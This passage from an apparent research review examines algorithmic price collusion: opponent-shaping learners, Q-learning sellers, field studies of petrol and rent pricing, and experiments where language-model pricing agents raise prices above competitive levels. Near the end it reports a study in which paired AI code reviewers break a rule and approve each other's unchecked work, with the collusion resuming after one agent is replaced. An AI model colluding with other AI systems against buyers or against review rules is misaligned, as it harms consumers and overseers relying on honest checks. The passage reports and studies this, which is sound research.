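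In October 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extended the approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each moved by answering with a single letter. The naive agent saw the rules and the last round's moves, and it updated its parameters after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. It updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for its effect on the other agent's learning.

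| Game | Two naive agents | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff changed | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so any gain for the shaper is a loss for its opponent. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safer for a player who doubts the other. In this game, the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag with it.

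In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its opponent almost as far as the game allows. The two players cooperated only after the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this favoured an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. The shaper therefore used its ability to steer a learner for whatever objective the researchers gave it. The experiments cover one small model and games with two choices, so they don't show how larger models that can negotiate in words would behave.

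*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* simulates a setting closer to an economy. Over a hundred simulated years, five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The shaping method, Advantage Alignment, gives an agent extra credit for actions that benefit the others when its own results so far have been better than expected. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than independent learners and spread investment more evenly among the companies. They also reduced climate risk to the lowest level possible in the simulation while spending less on mitigation.

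Agents trained directly on the sum of everyone's rewards did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors, apparently because each had trouble learning which results its own actions caused. However, the simulation originally had hardly any social dilemma. The researchers created one by making mitigation spending 70 times as effective at reducing risk, so the results are weak evidence about actual climate policy.

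### What LOLA would do to prices

If each seller in the duopoly can charge only 3.33 or 5, the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more when both charge 5 than when both charge 3.33, but if only one charges 3.33, it earns 27.8 and its rival earns 16.7. Cooperating means charging 5, and tit-for-tat means matching the rival's last price.

Foerster and colleagues did not study pricing. The calculation that follows is an illustration using their formula, not a published result. Let each seller's only parameter be its price, as in the first section. When seller 2 raises its price by 1, seller 1 sells one more unit and gains p1. When seller 1 raises its price by 1, seller 2's profit slope, 10 − 4p2 + p1, also rises by 1. The LOLA term is therefore k × p1, and seller 1 follows the slope

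10 − 4p1 + p2 + k × p1

With equal prices, this slope is zero at p = 10/(3 − k), so two LOLA sellers settle at 4 if k is 0.5 and at the monopoly price of 5 if k is 1. The same formula, with r in place of k, gives the price at which sellers settle if they leave rivals out of their demand estimates. A statistical error makes those sellers underestimate what a price cut would win, while LOLA sellers hold back from cutting because they expect the rival to follow.

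A value of 1 for k is hard to justify, though, because a naive seller with a step size above 0.5 never settles, even against a fixed price. Looking further ahead justifies only k = 0.25, because a naive rival's best reply rises by 0.25 when the other seller's price rises by 1. The price is then 3.64, which gives a collusion index of 0.18. The simplification in LOLA's derivation also raises the price. Without it, the sellers would settle at 10(1 + k)/(3 + 2k), which is 3.75 at k = 0.5 and only 4 at k = 1.

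Whether a seller would want to use LOLA also depends on k. The table uses the simplified formula.

| Assumed step k | Price if both use LOLA | Profit each | LOLA seller facing a naive one | Naive seller facing a LOLA one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both naive) | 3.33 | 22.22 | 22.22 | 22.22 |
| 0.25 | 3.64 | 23.14 | 22.32 | 23.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 24.00 | 22.19 | 23.96 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 20.66 | 26.45 |

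At k = 0.25, a seller earns more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever the rival uses. Against a naive rival, the LOLA seller charges 3.57, the same price as the Stackelberg leader in the previous section. At k = 0.5, LOLA is more profitable only if the rival uses it too. At k = 1, each seller earns more by staying naive, whatever the other does. Two sellers that each choose the more profitable method would therefore raise prices somewhat but would not reach the monopoly price.

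The calculation may understate the danger because its sellers choose only a price. The LOLA learners in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated by responding to the previous round. Sellers that can do the same might learn to match each other's price cuts, which could support higher prices than the formula predicts. This remains a guess, because the shaping experiments above did not include a market where sellers set prices.

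### The people outside the game

When sellers cooperate, they collude against buyers. Researchers can count a higher total reward in the prisoner's dilemma as success because that game affects only its players. A market also affects buyers, who are not players in this game. They appear only in the demand equations, and no learner's objective includes their losses. When the duopoly price rises from 3.33 to 4, the sellers together gain 3.6 per round and buyers lose 8.4.

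Researchers who work on cooperation between AI systems have acknowledged this problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that getting better at cooperating can harm people outside the cooperating group, for example by undermining useful competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and high prices in a market as the same phenomenon, and call any strategy other than constant defection collusive. They prove that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, if its initial estimates are optimistic enough and it rarely experiments. Choosing naive learning over aware learning therefore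 does not guarantee competition.

Whether awareness helps depends on whose welfare the objective includes. If each seller in the duopoly ignored its rival's learning but counted a fraction k of the rival's profit as its own, prices would again settle at 10/(3 − k). In this market, allowing for a rival's response therefore has the same effect on prices as valuing the rival's profit. A seller that wanted to beat its rival would give that profit a negative weight. If each seller subtracted half of the other's profit from its own, prices would settle at 10/3.5, or 2.86, well below the Nash price.

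Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, tested a related idea in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each of two Q-learning sellers stored its last 1,000 rounds and replayed eight of them at every update. For each situation and price, it also counted how often its rival had earned more. Sellers averse to underperforming replayed rounds with low counts more often, while sellers tolerant of it replayed rounds with high counts more often.

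Tolerant sellers reached an average profit index of 0.83. They kept learning from rounds in which their rival had undercut them, and Han argues that high prices require this kind of patience. Averse sellers competed prices down to the Nash level, even when their aversion was very slight. In most runs, their profits fell below the Nash level.

The effect varied with the market and the algorithm. Three sellers with the same tolerance had an average index of only 0.05, although greater tolerance raised it to 0.55. Sellers using deep Q-networks already charged close to the Nash price without any aversion, so adding it made little difference. Han's sellers also have to observe each other's profits, which most competitors could not do from day to day. But the preference itself is realistic. Han cites evidence that about 43 percent of S&P 500 firms tie executive pay to performance relative to other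 firms.

### When awareness does not hurt buyers

When sellers set prices and count only profit, the duopoly calculation supports the objection that awareness merely moves the harm from the sellers to buyers, who pay higher prices when the sellers cooperate. But in the stag hunt nobody outside the game loses when the players coordinate, and in the investment simulation outsiders would presumably benefit from lower climate risk.

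Awareness is also less of a concern when an agent uses it only to predict its rivals, which is called opponent modelling. Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets*, simulated repeated sealed-bid auctions with ten bidders, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. Eight bidders bid at random around fixed levels. The other two learned, and both valued the item more than the eight did. The learner that modelled each rival's bids won 58.2 percent of the auctions, and the one that treated rivals as part of the environment won 34.5 percent. They report the share of auctions won but not the profit, so the first learner may just have bid higher.

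In the duopoly, accurately predicting the rival's price does not change where prices settle. Once prices have stopped moving, the predicted price is the current one, and best replies to it lead to the Nash price. Prices rise above that level only when a seller also takes into account that it can influence its rival.

Even sellers that use this influence don't always raise prices. If the duopoly's sellers choose quantities instead, each expects its rival to cut back when it expands, so both expand. When each allows for the rival's full response, each produces 6.32 units instead of 6, and the price falls from 4 to 3.68. Each seller's profit drops from 24 to 23.3, and buyers gain 3.9. LOLA learners behave similarly in the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve. Lu and colleagues found that two of them averaged −85.96, on a scale where each player scores 0 if both swerve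 and −100 if they crash. Each kept going straight to make the other give way. Agents with this kind of awareness are still self-interested, and they cooperate only when an agent's own restraint encourages restraint in the other.

Outside observers can use opponent modelling too. In a simulated stock exchange, Mahfouz and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four types a trader belonged to, based on its orders and the state of the market. It was right 88 percent of the time. They suggest that regulators could use such models to detect manipulation, such as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to move the price. The simulated traders followed programmed strategies and were not trying to hide, so real manipulators would probably be harder to spot.

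The objective could also include buyers. If the duopoly's sellers cooperated fully to maximise their joint profit plus a fraction b of what buyers gain from their purchases beyond what they pay, they would charge 10(1 − b)/(2 − b). This price is the monopoly price of 5 at b = 0, equals the Nash price at b = 0.5, and falls to the sellers' cost of zero at b = 1. Full cooperation between sellers would therefore leave buyers no worse off than competition does if the sellers gave buyers' gains at least half the weight of their own profit. A seller that cares only about profit has no reason to adopt this objective.

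## Is there evidence from real markets?

Most of the results so far come from proofs and simulations, in which researchers know how every seller sets its price. In real markets, they usually see the prices but not the software that sets them. They can test whether prices rose after sellers adopted the software, but a rise could have at least four causes. The programs may be naive learners that overcharge through one of the mechanisms described earlier, or they may follow fixed rules that react to rivals' prices. Competitors may share a supplier that pools their data and recommends prices that suit them jointly. Or the software may adjust prices more closely to demand and costs, which would raise profits even for a seller with no rivals.

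### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute, and the paper's 2021 draft uses these reports for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. A station's margin, meaning its price minus tax and the regional wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents per litre.

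No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the final method in a summary with the same title. The team tracked four measures for each station: how many times a day it changed its price, and how it responded to competitors, crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

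Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that affect margins, such as better management. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a station's margin only by influencing whether it adopts. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, because headquarters often support new technology with training and subsidies. In the draft, a plain comparison showed a negligible effect on margins, while the instrumental variable estimate was an increase of 9 percent. The final estimate is about 15 percent.

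In postcodes with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in similar postcodes with no adopters. The draft reports that when both stations in a two-station postcode adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre and pump prices by 4 cents, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank. When only one adopted, average margins did not change.

Better forecasts of demand or costs should help a station whether or not its neighbour also has the software, so they do not easily explain this pattern. The researchers also found a much smaller effect for stations that were alone in their postcode, but that comparison is less convincing. In the draft, the estimated increase was 0.3 cents (standard error 0.5) for these stations and 0.9 cents (standard error 0.2) for the others, so the two effects could be equal. The draft's figures also imply that more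 than half of the stations alone in their postcode had a rival within five kilometres, which would hide part of any real difference. The two-station result is stronger, although only about 100 postcodes had two adopters.

A brand might also have changed its pricing policy in 2017 without installing learning software. The tests could then count its stations as adopters, and the instrumental-variable estimate of the software's effect would include any rise in their margins. The researchers found no effect when they used a randomly chosen brand as the instrument, but this does not rule out a policy change at the station's own brand.

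### What the petrol software may have learned

Suppliers reveal little about their programs, but the Danish company a2i Systems has published an outline of its own, which Assad and colleagues summarise in their draft. The program collects the station's prices and sales, competitors' prices, and information such as traffic. A neural network predicts outcomes from these data, and the program sets prices to meet the owner's goal. It uses rivals' prices as inputs without explicitly modelling how rivals behave, so it seems to be naive in the sense defined in the first section. The outline doesn't mention Q-learning or deliberate experiments. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations adopted the program widely, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that the company had never been active in Germany.

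Once both stations in a postcode had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but not more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to increase only about a year after both had adopted the programs. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable. In the duopoly, if a seller cuts its price from 5 to 3.75 and its rival matches the cut at once, the seller's profit falls from 25 to 23.4.

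A fixed rule that matches price cuts would have the same effect without any learning. The one-year delay is some evidence against this explanation, because such a rule would work from the first day, though rivals might need time to notice it. The delay is also far too short for the Q-learning described earlier. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed at least 400,000 rounds, while in the draft, a station whose price-setting frequency had changed made about nine price changes a day, or about 3,300 a year. If the petrol programs learned to avoid price wars, they either learned much faster than those sellers or had trained beforehand.

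### American apartment rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about who used which program. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out when apartment management companies had adopted pricing software, and combined this with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of that period, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. Two products, YieldStar and LRO, had similar market shares until December 2017, when YieldStar's owner, RealPage, bought LRO. RealPage has since faced lawsuits over the software.

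Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate two effects that software might have. It might help landlords adjust rents to market conditions, or it might recommend the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. In a recession, a landlord that responds quickly to the market lowers its rents and fills more apartments, while coordinating landlords keep rents up and accept more vacancies. From 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less and had higher occupancy than similar buildings without it. This is good evidence of an ordinary efficiency gain, which benefited renters at the time. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, the same buildings charged more and had lower occupancy, which either effect could explain.

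The researchers then compared neighbourhoods. If the software only makes rents more responsive, its users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. If its users are coordinating, their rents should rise and their occupancy should fall. The researchers found that rents rose and occupancy fell when more buildings used the same product, but found no significant effect when more buildings used the competing one. Costs that vary between neighbourhoods could still produce this result.

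For a more direct test, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then calculated the markup each landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and if it maximised the joint profit of all landlords using the same product. Before the merger, the joint-profit model fitted the data better for both products. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products, and the test was inconclusive for the merged company.

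The markups that the two models predict for 2019 differ by an average of $25 per apartment per month. This difference is not an observed rent increase. Across 4.2 million apartments, it comes to about $1.3 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion that Calder-Wang and Kim report. Their result raises doubts about the Boston simulation described earlier, which assumed that observed rents were competitive.

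The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates the effect of coordination, and calculates that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings uses a RealPage algorithm. Its estimate of the effect does not independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's, because the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its demand estimates from an earlier version of their paper. In those estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent on its own loses about 4.8 percent of its demand, but if all buildings raise rents by 1 percent, they lose only about 1.9 percent.

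The council assumes that the elasticity of demand facing a landlord falls linearly from 4.8 to 1.9 as more landlords use the software. If a quarter of landlords used it, the elasticity would be about 4.1. A landlord facing a constant elasticity e maximises its profit by charging e/(e − 1) times its cost, so rents would be about 5 percent higher than with no coordination. This estimate is rough because, as the council acknowledges, the elasticity would change as rents rose.

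Pooled data could also raise rents without coordination, by giving each landlord a more accurate picture of demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a way to check this. It calculates which landlords' costs could explain the observed rents under any pattern of shared information, assuming that no landlord punishes another for cutting its rent. If only implausible costs fit, better information could not be the whole explanation.

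### Online retailers and marketplace sellers

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) tracked the hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines at five large online retailers. The fastest retailers reacted quickly to slower rivals' price changes, as an automated rule would. A retailer that changed its prices daily charged about 10 percent more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those that changed them weekly charged about 30 percent more.

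Brown and MacKay explain this without collusion or learning. Suppose seller 1 in the duopoly can change its price only once a week, while seller 2 immediately gives its best reply. Seller 1 then acts as the Stackelberg leader described earlier, so both prices are above the Nash price, and the slower seller charges more than the faster one. In Brown and MacKay's model, a difference in speed leads to prices between the Nash and Stackelberg outcomes. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, a 2022 law article that MacKay co-wrote, argues on this basis that pricing algorithms can harm consumers even in competitive markets.

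The observed price gaps fit the theory, but they do not measure the effect of the software. The five retailers may also differ in other ways, such as delivery, reputation and how often their customers compare prices. The theory also seems to conflict with the petrol study, where margins did not change if only one of two stations adopted. One possible reason is that the petrol software gave adopters little advantage in speed. In the 2021 draft, stations whose response times had changed took 54 minutes on average to react to a rival, down from 64. A retailer that reacts within hours to a rival's weekly prices has a much larger advantage.

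Evidence from Amazon also mostly concerns pricing rules. The first section's figure for automated Amazon vendors comes from Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), who identified these vendors by checking whether their prices followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. This method works well for finding rules that track a competitor, but it could miss a learner whose price follows no simple target.

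Musolff (2022) studied the repricing tools that Amazon sellers use. Lee's paper on pricing by language models, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), describes the patterns Musolff found as consistent with tacit collusion, meaning high prices without an explicit agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the same work as evidence that such tools can raise prices, and add that the tools typically cannot learn. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, cites *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Hanspach and colleagues' study of the Dutch marketplace bol.com, in which the outcome varied with the number of algorithms competing. Sellers on such platforms compete through advertising as well as price, and *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) extends the research to algorithms that handle both.

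### Which explanations can researchers separate?

Lee calls the field evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial". That is fair for the petrol and rent studies taken together, but the evidence on why prices rise is weaker.

| Explanation | German petrol | US apartments | Online medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains | Do not explain why all stations had to adopt | Visible in the recession | Not tested |
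| Rules that react to rivals | Fit the faster matching of price cuts | Unlikely, since RealPage says it does not price from comparable buildings | Fit the quick reactions |
| Shared supplier | Unknown, because suppliers are unknown | Fits the effect within each product | Not needed |
| Naive learning | Fits the one-year delay | Possible | Not needed |

Efficiency gains are the easiest to separate from the rest, because they should not depend on what software a competitor uses. The other three are harder to tell apart. Clark and Ershov say they could not observe whether neighbouring petrol stations used the same program or different ones.

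In the rent study, the effect occurs among landlords who use the same product and not between users of different products. This appears to point to a shared supplier, but naive learning could produce the same pattern. If landlords who use the same product adjust their rents at the same times and in similar ways, a program that left competitors out of its demand estimate would set rents too high, because of the omitted-variable bias described earlier. In the duopoly, that bias can raise prices to the monopoly level, where a test based on markups cannot distinguish such sellers from ones that coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and say they cannot explain how the coordination arises. The airline described in the first section is a rare case in which researchers have read the pricing code.

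### People against trained programs

Werner avoided the problem of unknown software by running a market in which people competed against Q-learners. Two or three sellers with no production costs offered the same product to 60 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 4. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the cheapest seller won every buyer. The benchmark Nash price was 1, and the monopoly price was 4. After each round, the game had a 5 percent chance of ending.

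The program came from ten million simulated markets for each number of sellers. Werner selected the one that earned the most from all possible starting situations while staying close to a best response to its training partners. It had learned a form of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise almost always charged 1. It did not keep learning during the experiment.

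Werner recruited 313 people, who played three games online and were paid 11.30 euros on average. The table gives the average market price over all three games or, for markets without people, the average price after training.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
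| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the results resemble those from the petrol stations. Replacing one person with a program made no significant difference, but replacing both raised the price almost to the monopoly level. The human baseline was already high, since pairs of people charged far more than the Nash price. People also improved with practice, and by the third game groups of three people charged an average of 2.40, which was not statistically different from the price charged by three programs.

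The way people responded to the program explains the mixed results. In the last game, an estimated 61 percent of those facing one program always charged 4, while 29 percent tried to exploit it. An exploiter charged 3 when the program was about to charge 4, won all the buyers and earned 180, then charged 1 in the next round to bring the program back to 4. Against one program, this averages 105 per round, less than the 120 from always charging 4. Against two programs, it averages 100, more than the 80 from always charging 4. When two people faced one program, they had to coordinate with each other either to cooperate with it or to exploit it. Most failed, and their prices usually stayed near 1.

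The experiment shows that trained Q-learners can keep prices higher than people do, at least in a small market with six possible prices. It is weaker evidence about actual firms, because their managers have more experience and more at stake than the participants did, and can replace a program that loses money.

### Do firms use such algorithms, and could they learn in time?

Sceptics object that Q-learning takes too many rounds to matter. Werner agrees that it is usually too slow to train in a live market. For example, with the settings used for the selected two-seller program, a learner would still choose more than 1 percent of its prices at random until it had played about 460 million rounds, which would take almost 900 years at one price change per minute.

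Werner replies that a firm can train its program against copies of itself in a simulated market and then release it, as developers have done with programs that play Go. But a firm has to estimate its demand, whereas the rules of Go are known exactly. Werner thinks modern methods make this reasonable, but if the estimate leaves out something important, the program will learn to price for the wrong market.

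A program trained in private must also work with an unfamiliar competitor. As described earlier, trained Q-learners usually lost their high prices when researchers gave them new partners. Werner's results suggest that careful selection can solve this problem in a simple market with two sellers, because all 100 of the best programs had learned the same rule. But with three sellers, about half of the best programs had learned longer punishments, and four in five of those were unique.

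The other objection is that firms do not use these algorithms at all. Werner cites researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, who reported that a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning outperformed its earlier methods, and a large Chinese hotel group that uses reinforcement learning to set discounts. In a survey of repricing tools by Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), also cited by Werner, 27 percent of the tools learned by themselves, according to their suppliers, and 44 percent of the providers used simpler methods, such as fixed rules. Zalando, Walmart and other large retailers combine machine learning with numerical optimisation, which seems closer to estimate-then-optimise than to Q-learning.

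*A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) takes up the earlier doubt about whether high prices among learning agents are collusion or the result of poor optimisation and unstable learning. Buyers pay the higher price in either case.

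## Do pricing agents built on language models behave the same way?

Unlike the learners described so far, a large language model starts out with a lot of information about markets. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then adjust it to give answers that people prefer. To use one for pricing, a firm sends it written instructions, called a prompt, and recent sales data, and the model returns a price.

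In the experiments below, unlike the opponent-shaping experiments, researchers do not train the model while it trades, so no update rule treats rivals as part of the environment. Each round adds new figures to the prompt, and the model can usually leave notes for the next round. Any disregard for other sellers comes from the model's earlier training and from its instructions. It is usually told to pursue one firm's long-run profit, with no mention of buyers' interests or how rivals learn. The model may still allow for rivals' reactions, because its training text includes discussions of price wars and cartels, whereas a Q-learner has to go through price wars before its estimates reflect them.

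### How wording moved prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two sellers run by language models in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each seller received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written the round before. The prompt left out the demand equation and the fact that the rival was a program, and it did not suggest cooperating or retaliating. The sellers could communicate only through their prices. Both used GPT-4 (version 0613), the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller.

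The pricing agents were given one of two prompts, P1 or P2, which both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 added that the seller should not take actions that "undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level over 21 runs each. Under P2, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. Under P1, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits were close to the maximum.

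The remark about lower prices in prompt P2 gave the model no new information, since P1 sellers answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether undercutting usually sells more. The prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. When a P1 seller faced a P2 seller, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the P2 seller charged less and earned more.

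In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning. The average price was 1.79, a price index of about 0.7. The profit index was lower, at 0.43, which can happen if prices in some runs exceed the monopoly price or the two sellers charge different prices.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, in the same market and gave each seller a discount factor in its prompt. Over ten runs, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. Two sellers with a discount factor of zero, which were supposed to count only current profit, settled at the Nash price.

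Differences between the sellers brought prices down. Prices averaged 1.62 when one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, and 1.58 when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The better-informed seller tried raising its price, got no response and settled just below its rival.

Adding a third seller raised the price, while adding a fourth and a fifth lowered it. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. These figures all use the Nash price for two sellers as the competitive level. The Nash price falls as sellers join, so the figures understate how far prices stayed above it. The table uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

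| Patient sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Prices therefore reached the full monopoly level with three sellers and were still about 15 percent above the Nash price with five. The five-seller runs never settled. Their figure is an average of the lowest prices in the final round, so it probably understates what buyers paid.

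The swings were much larger with GPT-5-mini, which was tested in five runs per setting. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At 2.31, each earns only about 7 percent more than at the Nash price. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, barely above their cost of 1 and far below the Nash price. Each earns about a tenth of its Nash profit at 1.05, so they were not maximising current profit either. When the patient sellers were also told to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04. The direction of these changes matches economic theory, but their size does not.

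### Mixing models from four companies

Lee tested what happens when competing firms buy their language models from different suppliers. The market is the same logit model with four sellers, so the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran on gemini-3.1-flash-lite, claude-haiku-4-5, gpt-5-nano and deepseek-flash, each developer's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They saw the last 20 rounds and could write a short plan and insight after each round. Lee tested eleven combinations of models using a version of P1, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

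| Models in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
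| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit index doesn't always mean low prices. In most of the runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to around 3, so high that many buyers left the market. On average, buyers there were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

Gemini sellers did the most to raise prices. Before seeing any sales, they opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude sellers opened at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price because Gemini's prices were highest both at the start and when they levelled off.

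However, Gemini sellers did not collect most of the gain. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price earned each DeepSeek seller more profit than each Gemini seller, a difference equal to 28 percent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Economists have long predicted that followers gain this advantage under price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others sell more by charging slightly less. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than any partner, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

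The profit ranking is well supported for markets with two models, since it held in 99.95 percent of Lee's statistical resamples. Lee writes that it also held in the market with all four models, but Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. The evidence that mixing models in itself changes prices is weaker. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the seven mixtures had a clear effect in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

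This seems to conflict with Keppo and colleagues' finding that differences between sellers bring high prices down. But they mostly varied the sellers' instructions, data or type of algorithm. When they paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the price stayed at 1.78. Firms that differ only in which language model they buy may therefore still overcharge.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put pairs of identical models into a Cournot market with more than one product. According to Lee's summary, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 sellers each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation is efficient when costs differ, but complete withdrawal leaves each product with a single seller. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) built on this setting with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4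 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

### Do high prices survive a change of partner?

Trained Q-learners usually stopped charging high prices when researchers paired them with new rivals, because each had adapted to the rival it trained with. A language model has not trained with any particular rival, so there is less reason to expect its prices to fall when it meets a new one. In Lee's runs, Claude and Gemini started with no shared history but reached the highest profit index of any combination.

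The results differ when the language model's partner learns by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues paired their model with trained Q-learners, and the pairs never settled in 1,000 rounds. Final prices were 2 percent above the Nash level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above it if the Q-learner continued. In Bichler and colleagues' study of language-model sellers, one version earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit against four standard learners over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Another version did worse against faster learners. One learner that could work out what every price would have earned stayed just below the language model's price and took 71 percent of the profit.

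Replacing a rival after prices have risen differs from starting with an unfamiliar one. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested replacement outside markets, in a task where two agents check each other's code. Their reward favours approval, but a rule forbids them to approve work without seeing its full log, which is too long to send. Once both agents were breaking the rule, Cahyono replaced one with a fresh copy. Mutual approval returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. With two fresh agents, mutual approval appeared within five rounds in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. Erasing both agents' memories ended mutual approval, at least once the reward had stopped.

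Cahyono also tried a Bertrand market with GPT-6-Luna, but could not use it to test replacement because fresh agents did not start at competitive prices. In such a market, replacing a seller might therefore change little, even if nothing carries over from the old partner.

### Do they need repeated interaction?

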